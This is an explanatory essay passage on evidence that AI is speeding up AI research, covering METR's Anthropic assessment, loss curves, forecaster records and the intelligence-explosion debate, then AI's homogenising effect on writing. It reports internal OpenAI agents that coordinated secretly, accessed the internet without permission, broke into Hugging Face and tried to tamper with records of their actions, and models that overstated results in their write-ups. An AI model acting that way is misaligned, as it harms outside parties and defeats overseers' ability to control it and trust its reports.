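METR, an outside group, has since checked how much difference all this makes to Anthropic's progress. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

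METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| How METR estimated it | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
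| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, so it made nearly two years of its former progress in one year. The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, or that its earlier scores may have understated its progress. If they did, the true acceleration is probably nearer to 1.4.

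METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. With an 80 per cent share, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier level if the total rise was to 1.9 times, or to about 1.3 times if it was to 1.4 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably helped to start it in late 2025.

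The 80 per cent is a judgement, and the public can't see much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence on the self-improvement loop. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

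METR also disclosed that Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR said that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

None of this suggests that METR wanted to find an acceleration, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that its team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. The company's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic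 thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy compares present progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and requires AI to be a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic told investors that it might cross it imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed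 an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Could one large model explain it?

The title of Ramez Naam's September 2026 article, *Where's the intelligence explosion?*, is a reasonable question to ask about the public models. Mowshowitz, who believes the acceleration is real, accepts that public scores alone could show a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. So few leading models come out each year that a straight line with one jump and a curve that bends upwards can fit the scores about equally well, so curve fitting can't settle which is right.

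*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, gives a reason to expect a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's previous best models. If Anthropic had spent an unusual amount of compute on it, progress would slow towards its old pace as compute returned to its trend. Anthropic might also optimise its models for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its own index exaggerate the gain.

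Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against this explanation. Mowshowitz says that the single jump no longer fits once they are included, and that they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR is also confident that training compute did not grow unusually fast, which is further evidence against it. Optimising for benchmarks is harder to rule out. METR warns that the models are getting close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and that it is uncertain how well scores on well-specified tasks reflect real-world ability. METR's *Notes* cite a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

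The earlier period in METR's comparison begins in March 2024, a month before the public version of the index began to rise 90 per cent faster, so the comparison starts from a pace that was already high by historical standards. Epoch AI links that acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. If the public and internal indexes are comparable, the two accelerations together make progress about 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024, or 2.7 times with METR's lower figure. However, METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

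### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' productivity by much more, because researchers supply only some of the inputs.

AI capability grows through both more training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If algorithms supplied two thirds of past progress, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

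Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that one can partly make up for the other (ρ = 0 in the CES formula). The pace of research then rises with the square root of labour, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human staff is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that, after several months of this, researchers must now be about 10 times as productive as they would be without AI, as if each lived through ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

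The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, and algorithms supplying half of past progress, the second step gives a little over 3 instead of 9. The result rises if labour is a poorer substitute for compute than Cotra assumes. If ρ is −0.4, the figure from American manufacturing, labour would have to increase about 22-fold to make research three times as fast. The reports from staff have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys. Cotra's method does explain how very large gains for individual researchers could add up to only a doubling for the company, and why that doubling would be hard to sustain.

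### Two records of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of training. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of their trend lines.

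If a model typically gave the correct next piece of code a 40 per cent probability, a fall in loss of 0.156 over a year at the new rate would raise that to 47 per cent, compared with 41 per cent after a year at the old rate. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that one of its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

Better methods, more compute or a change in the training text could each make loss fall faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which OpenAI's chart leaves out. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from better algorithms, let alone from algorithms that AI helped to find. Raschka also mentions that companies make some of their gains by working out how much code to put in the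 training text. Since OpenAI's test consists of code, adding more code could lower this loss more than it improves the model's predictions of other text.

Another possibility, which fits the figures fairly well, is that OpenAI put off improvements for years and then made them all at once. Loss fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. The slow line in METR's fit therefore averages one early drop with a plateau of almost three years. If better methods and data accumulated during the plateau and OpenAI began to use them together in 2026, loss would fall steeply even if researchers were finding improvements no faster than before.

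The change looks smaller over the whole record. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 in late 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year, so the recent pace is two to three times the average, not seven. A backlog of delayed work would also run out eventually, so it will no longer be a convincing explanation if loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. As 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports, it runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than the ones before it and a much higher capability score than the best model Anthropic had released. A steep fall at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's fall came only from its choice of test. Both companies could still have had a backlog,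 since both had put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far less. People had often assumed more. His statement agrees with METR's finding that compute did not drive Anthropic's acceleration, but it does not cover the internal models or the compute Anthropic spent on experiments.

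Other measures don't have a sevenfold break in February 2026, and there is no reason to expect one, because benchmark scores also reflect training that loss doesn't measure. Capability was already rising quickly during the years when loss was flat, so the later fall in loss added to progress already under way.

### What AI cannot yet do alone

A company can make progress twice as fast while people still come up with most of the important ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". One Anthropic employee said that people have ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

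In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent one.

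*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two questions from research that was not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both sets of results. Two questions is a very small sample, and the models of July 2026 are no longer the best. Still, the outcome is similar to Epoch AI's, in that the agents handled the experiments capably but were much worse at interpreting the results.

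In an Anthropic project in April 2026, AI agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

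Agents could try one idea after another on that problem and use the score to check whether each had worked. But a clear score is evidently not enough, because Epoch AI's task also had a measurable gain. The human comparison probably matters too, since two people working for a week are much easier to beat than a method that stood out among everything the field had recently tried. This supports Nathan Lambert's view that the research AI can automate is still narrow, though there is now enough of it to affect a company's overall pace.

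Evidence from outside the companies would help, because companies can't redact it. METR's *Notes* describe two attempts to use it. In April 2026 METR sorted human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records for signs that discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were accelerating. Counting discoveries avoids the need to choose a capability scale, but the count also depends on how many people are searching, how much they spend and which discoveries they report.

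### A faster pace or an accelerating one

METR's estimate compares the average pace of progress in two periods. Very different patterns could produce an average of 1.9, as the made-up figures below show. Each row gives the pace as a multiple of the earlier period's average.

| Pattern | Four quarters of the first year | First-year average | Second-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary burst | 2.5, 2.5, 1.6, 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
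| A lasting step up | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| A steady rise | 1.3, 1.7, 2.1, 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

A single jump at Mythos Preview would look like the first row, but the internal models make that unlikely. A one-off improvement in how people work would look like the second row. For example, if every researcher got a good coding agent and the agents then stopped improving, the company would move at a steady, faster pace until harder ideas slowed it down. The 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI reported may have been a step of this kind. Companies learned to train reasoning models, and progress sped up without AI having to do any of the research.

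That step did not affect every ability. An index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, fitted a single straight line with no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on that sort of task.

The self-improvement loop should produce something like the third row, because each better model should speed up research more than the last. But even a steady rise would not prove that the acceleration sustains itself, because AI companies keep adding staff and chips, and the definition requires progress to keep speeding up with those inputs held fixed.

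Cunningham and colleagues found a way to test this without waiting for a company to stop buying chips. They compare how much research productivity has to rise with each unit of capability and how much it actually does. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Better algorithms raise capability. On a scale such as Epoch AI's index, each doubling of efficiency adds roughly the same number of units.
2. Ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. With a return to research of about 1, which is their estimate, research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the percentage growth rate from falling.
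3. If staff and compute are fixed, the extra effort has to come from AI making research more productive.
4. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each unit of capability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Five rises of 15 per cent multiply to a doubling, so this is the threshold you would get if a doubling of efficiency added about five units.
5. Their estimate of the actual rise is about 9 per cent per unit.

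Over five units, 9 per cent compounds to 54 per cent. AI would supply about half of the extra research effort needed as ideas get harder to find, and progress would gradually slow unless the company kept adding people and chips. On these figures, AI is making research faster, but not yet by enough to sustain the acceleration on its own.

The estimate of 9 per cent is rising, though, and would only have to reach 15 per cent for the loop to sustain its own pace. It could rise that far if models take over tasks that were holding back the rest of the work, such as choosing which experiments to run. Once the figure passed 15 per cent, growth would stop slowing and begin to speed up, very gradually at first. At 18 per cent, five units would make research about 2.3 times as productive, more than enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find.

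The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the return to research, r. With the same five units per doubling, it would be about 12 per cent if r were 1.2 and just under 10 per cent if r were 1.5. Those higher values of r come from studies that count only researchers' labour, so they can't simply replace an estimate that also counts compute. But a moderate error in either number could put present AI on the other side of the threshold. Using revenue to buy more chips would also lower the threshold in practice, because AI's contribution to research would not have to sustain the acceleration by itself.

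Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the following year. Readers would want to check this finding against the bottlenecks covered in the last two sections, such as compute for experiments and model training time, but Anthropic redacted the details.

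## What researchers and forecasters expect, and whether the question matters

We can't yet tell from the measurements whether the pace has increased to a lasting new level or the acceleration is reinforcing itself, so expectations about an intelligence explosion still depend heavily on judgement. Informed people disagree by decades. Their opinions are evidence, but how much weight they deserve depends on who gave them, what question they were answering and how well such people have predicted AI before.

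### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Everyone heard the same definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

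Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 also raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

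Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Some company researchers said they had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out false. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to over-promise. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a divide even if nobody changed their mind.

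Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general, and Field and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree. They also took place just before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

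### What the large surveys asked

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* polled 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One question was about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Roughly half the respondents gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. That is surprisingly high support for such a strong claim, which covers all technology and not just AI. But the question was conditional on AI already doing nearly all the research, so the answers don't show how soon anyone expected this acceleration.

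Answers about dates depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median respondent gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that researchers who are optimistic about AI are overrepresented.

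The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reports what they said in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

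- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would happen before 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, and their median date on the same assumption was 2047. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s.

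This milestone is harder to reach than automated AI research, because a company could automate its own research with a model that it never sold and that was useless for legal work. Still, an intelligence explosion in 2028 would probably produce AGI by this definition within a few years, so the median expert evidently thought an explosion that early was unlikely.

The panel's question closest to the singularity was how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 per cent with agriculture, and 11 per cent with the rise of humans. Their expectations had risen slightly in nine months.

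### How good the forecasts have been

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Some of those forecasts can now be checked, and so far the company heads' predictions have been more accurate.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Median expert: AI solves 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
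| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Median of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024: AI solves an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026 |

The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The other forecasts, and all the results, come from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Assuming that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would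 have produced good forecasts. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the result favors his view, but he reports that most of his own numerical misses were also underestimates of the pace of progress.

This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to adopt the companies' view of an explosion. Progress could be faster than every forecast and still be steady, without any feedback loop. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

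### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, warned governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

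Their argument begins with how much research AI already does. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If recent trends continue, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take a person several months.

Next they estimate how many AI researchers a company could then run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, per day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on what would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no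 more computing power than present models, which may be optimistic, since models often do better when they generate more text.

This workforce would then make itself larger and more capable in a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet reached the point where the loop would cause an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They also acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Their central estimates of r, the returns to research, are above the threshold of 1 in all three fields, but two of the three 90 per cent ranges (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2) include values at which progress would fizzle out. They call the evidence on compute mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

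Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, rightly stresses that those who argue for acting now consider an explosion far from certain. Their case rests on the size of the risks and the shortage of time. If years of progress took only months, governments could not write laws or build defences after an explosion had started. Someone who put the chance of an explosion at 10 per cent could accept this argument.

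### Where Cotra and Erdil disagree

Ajeya Cotra draws a much more definite forecast from METR's report on Anthropic. Cotra puts the current gain in researchers' productivity at about tenfold and supposes that better models will keep increasing it. If this acceleration compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that superintelligence will arrive within a year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have also moved their dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. The term means roughly that a company would choose a research team made up only of AIs over the world's best human team working without AI. Before METR's report, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

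Ege Erdil, who helped produce several of the standard estimates of r, expects a longer wait. In a debate of 27 November 2026, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

You could accept METR's estimate in full and still agree with Erdil. The two forecasts differ on whether the acceleration will compound. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, so two years' worth takes one year. The made-up cases below show how long ten years' worth would take, depending on what happens to the pace after each two years' worth.

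| The pace then | Months for each two years' worth | Total |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 1.9 years |
| stays the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| falls by a fifth | 12, 15, 19, 23, 29 | 8.2 years |

All three cases look the same for the first year. The pace can keep doubling only if extra AI labour more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find and for a supply of compute that grows much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI does not yet raise research productivity enough to sustain the acceleration, which supports Erdil's view for now. But AI's contribution is growing, as it should be if Cotra is right. If Anthropic's pace is still about double in late 2027, Cotra's extrapolation will have failed.

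### Do the companies gain from this talk?

A company that may be about to build superintelligence is an attractive investment. Lermen (2026) reports that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and advises readers to keep in mind that such statements come from commercial companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's report appeared in the month when Anthropic planned to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had commissioned the report and had removed the evidence that METR found most useful.

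These are good reasons not to take the companies' word for it, but not reasons to think the claims are false, since a company would have the same motive to announce an acceleration whether or not there was one. The motive also doesn't explain why people without shares to sell agree. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, concedes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that companies have an incentive to create hype, but replies that Hinton and Bengio also expect superintelligence soon. This reply is partly convincing, though at least five of the 22 people who wrote the September warning have ties to AI companies. Todd's scores are a better answer, since they show that company leaders' predictions have been only modestly overstated so far.

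The redactions are a bigger problem than the motive. If Anthropic had published the evidence, outsiders could have checked it instead of guessing at the company's intentions.

Salvaggio also has an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He compares a closed self-improvement loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of music. Agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, and so far they have been bad at noticing when a line of research has failed. The comparison is too strong for AI research as a whole, because each experiment adds information the model didn't have. But an agent learns little from experiments that all test the same idea, so a lack of variety could well limit self-improvement.

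### What depends on the answer

Thorstad examines a well-known argument that AI poses an extreme risk, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It combines the singularity hypothesis with two other claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a system at any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. If all three claims are true, a superintelligent machine might take what it needed from people even if it did not hate them.

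Thorstad argues that the case is harder to make without the singularity. This seems right, because the argument relies on the explosion to produce a machine powerful enough to overcome everyone else and to leave people no time to notice and correct a mistake. If AI improved gradually, developers would get many chances to find faults in weaker systems, and rival systems might keep any one of them in check. Thorstad doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and an argument that used only the other two claims would have to be judged separately.

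AI has already caused harm without an intelligence explosion. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to do alone. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. None of this required superintelligence, and more capable agents could do more harm in the same way even if progress never sped up again.

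The economics writer Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion is the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. There is a good case for this view, since whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on what the model can do, not on how fast its successor arrives. People can also test for that ability now, whereas they may argue about r for years. And if the case for AI safety seems to depend on an explosion, anyone who doubts the explosion has an excuse to ignore the other risks.

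But some risks depend on speed. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Faster progress therefore helps the attacker more. Speed also affects the balance of power. A country six months behind can ordinarily catch up before its rival's lead matters much, but during an intelligence explosion that lead might be decisive. A country that feared this might threaten to attack first.

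The likelihood of an intelligence explosion matters more for some policies than for others. Testing models for dangerous abilities and securing them against theft make sense however fast AI improves. Limits on how much capability may rise in a given period, or a way to shut down automated research at short notice, are much more useful if an explosion is likely. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about fixed "red lines" that would trigger a strong response, partly because a limit precise enough to enforce may not match the danger. Almost all of them favoured making companies disclose more. Chan and colleagues likewise want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast efficiency is improving and how they divide spending between people and compute. Collecting those figures would waste little effort if no explosion is coming, and Cotra and Erdil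 would need them to settle their disagreement.

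## How AI changes the way people write and speak

AI can change language whether or not it ever speeds up its own development. Hundreds of millions of people now get help with their writing from a small number of language models. If those models all push in the same direction, people's writing may become more alike. Researchers call this homogenisation, and when they apply the word to writing and speech they can mean three different things:

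- Texts that AI has edited resemble one another more than the originals did.
- People's own language changes, even when they write or speak without AI.
- The language of a whole society becomes less varied.

The first claim could be true without the second if people drop the AI's wording as soon as they stop using the AI. The second could be true without the third if people pick up new words but keep their old ones.

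### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of vocabulary divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so it scores 0.8. Long texts score lower because words recur, so researchers often average the ratio over a moving window of fixed length. Another measure, MTLD, is the average number of words it takes for the ratio to drop below a set level.

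These measures describe variety within a text, while homogenisation is about differences between texts. One kind of variety can rise while the other falls, as in this made-up example.

| Different words per 100 | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI editing | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| After AI editing | 62 | 70 | 78 | 70 |

Every writer's vocabulary has grown richer, but writers now differ less from one another. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) has fallen by 36 per cent.

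Even the variance in how many different words writers use doesn't measure whether they use the same ones. Three writers who each use 70 different words per 100 might all use the same 70 or have hardly any in common. Measuring that overlap requires comparing the texts directly, for example by counting the phrases they share.

### What happens when AI edits a text

The largest study of AI editing is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. In one test, they had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT came out. They scored each text's complexity on four features of vocabulary and one of sentence structure.

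Rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21 to 50 per cent and hardly changed the meaning. Variance uses squared distances, so the typical distance from the average fell by less, 11 to 29 per cent. In one exception, the variance rose by about a quarter when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though this was not statistically significant on the study's main test.

Sourati and colleagues also trained software to guess authors' traits from their original texts, then tested it on the AI-edited versions. For speeches in the US Congress, its score for guessing the speaker's party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where chance would give 0.49. It also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often in the edited speeches. Some of the drop may have occurred because the software had not been trained on edited text. The study also lists links between words and traits that AI editing "largely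 erased" or weakened, but some of these barely changed. The correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060 and was no longer statistically significant.

The rewriting test is good evidence that these models narrow differences when they rewrite a whole text and the writer accepts every change. Real writers often use AI in other ways. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic and let a randomly chosen group use AI. About 70 per cent of that group did so, most often to have a concept explained. Their essays were no more alike than those of the students who couldn't use it.

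AI's effect on writing also depends on the instructions it is given. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays and found that AI made them more alike in some aspects of structure and less alike in others. With the same model, a more specific prompt made the essays less alike in depth of argument instead of more alike.

### Why training favours common phrasing

Sourati and colleagues trace the narrowing to both pretraining, where models learn to predict text, and the later stages of training. If 60 per cent of writers would use "explore" in a certain sentence, 30 per cent "examine" and 10 per cent "probe", a model that always picked the most likely word would write "explore" every time.

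Chatbots usually favour the likelier words, which makes their writing less varied. Prediction alone doesn't require this, since a model that picked each word as often as people do would preserve the variety of human writing. The later stages of training can narrow the choice further. When people score the answers, the taste of a fairly small group of raters affects what everyone else receives.

This would also explain why early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" so much, although the word was never common. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) presents human feedback as a plausible source of the overuse and suggests that certain words may serve as a sign of quality.

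### Marker words in scientific papers

Words that AI overuses can help to show how much writing it has edited. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this method to 1.19 million biomedical papers, using a list of 379 such words. One of them is simply "these":

1. From the trend between 2018 and 2022, they expected 33 per cent of abstracts to contain "these" in December 2025.
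2. The actual figure was 50 per cent, an excess of 17 percentage points.
3. The extra abstracts must come from the 67 per cent that would not otherwise have contained the word.
4. If AI put "these" into every abstract it edited, it must have edited 17/67, or about 25 per cent.

AI doesn't add the word "these" to every abstract it edits, so 25 per cent is a minimum. Holzwarth and colleagues got closer to the true share by searching for a large set of marker words, since nearly every edited paper should contain at least one. They estimate that 89 per cent of papers showed signs of AI editing by the end of 2025. In passages of equal length, the signs were about twice as common in the discussion of results as in the description of methods.

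The 89 per cent figure is the share of papers with any AI editing, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote most of the text. It also depends on the assumption that human habits would have continued along the old trend, which means a scientist who picked up a word from other people's papers and typed it unaided would count as an AI user.

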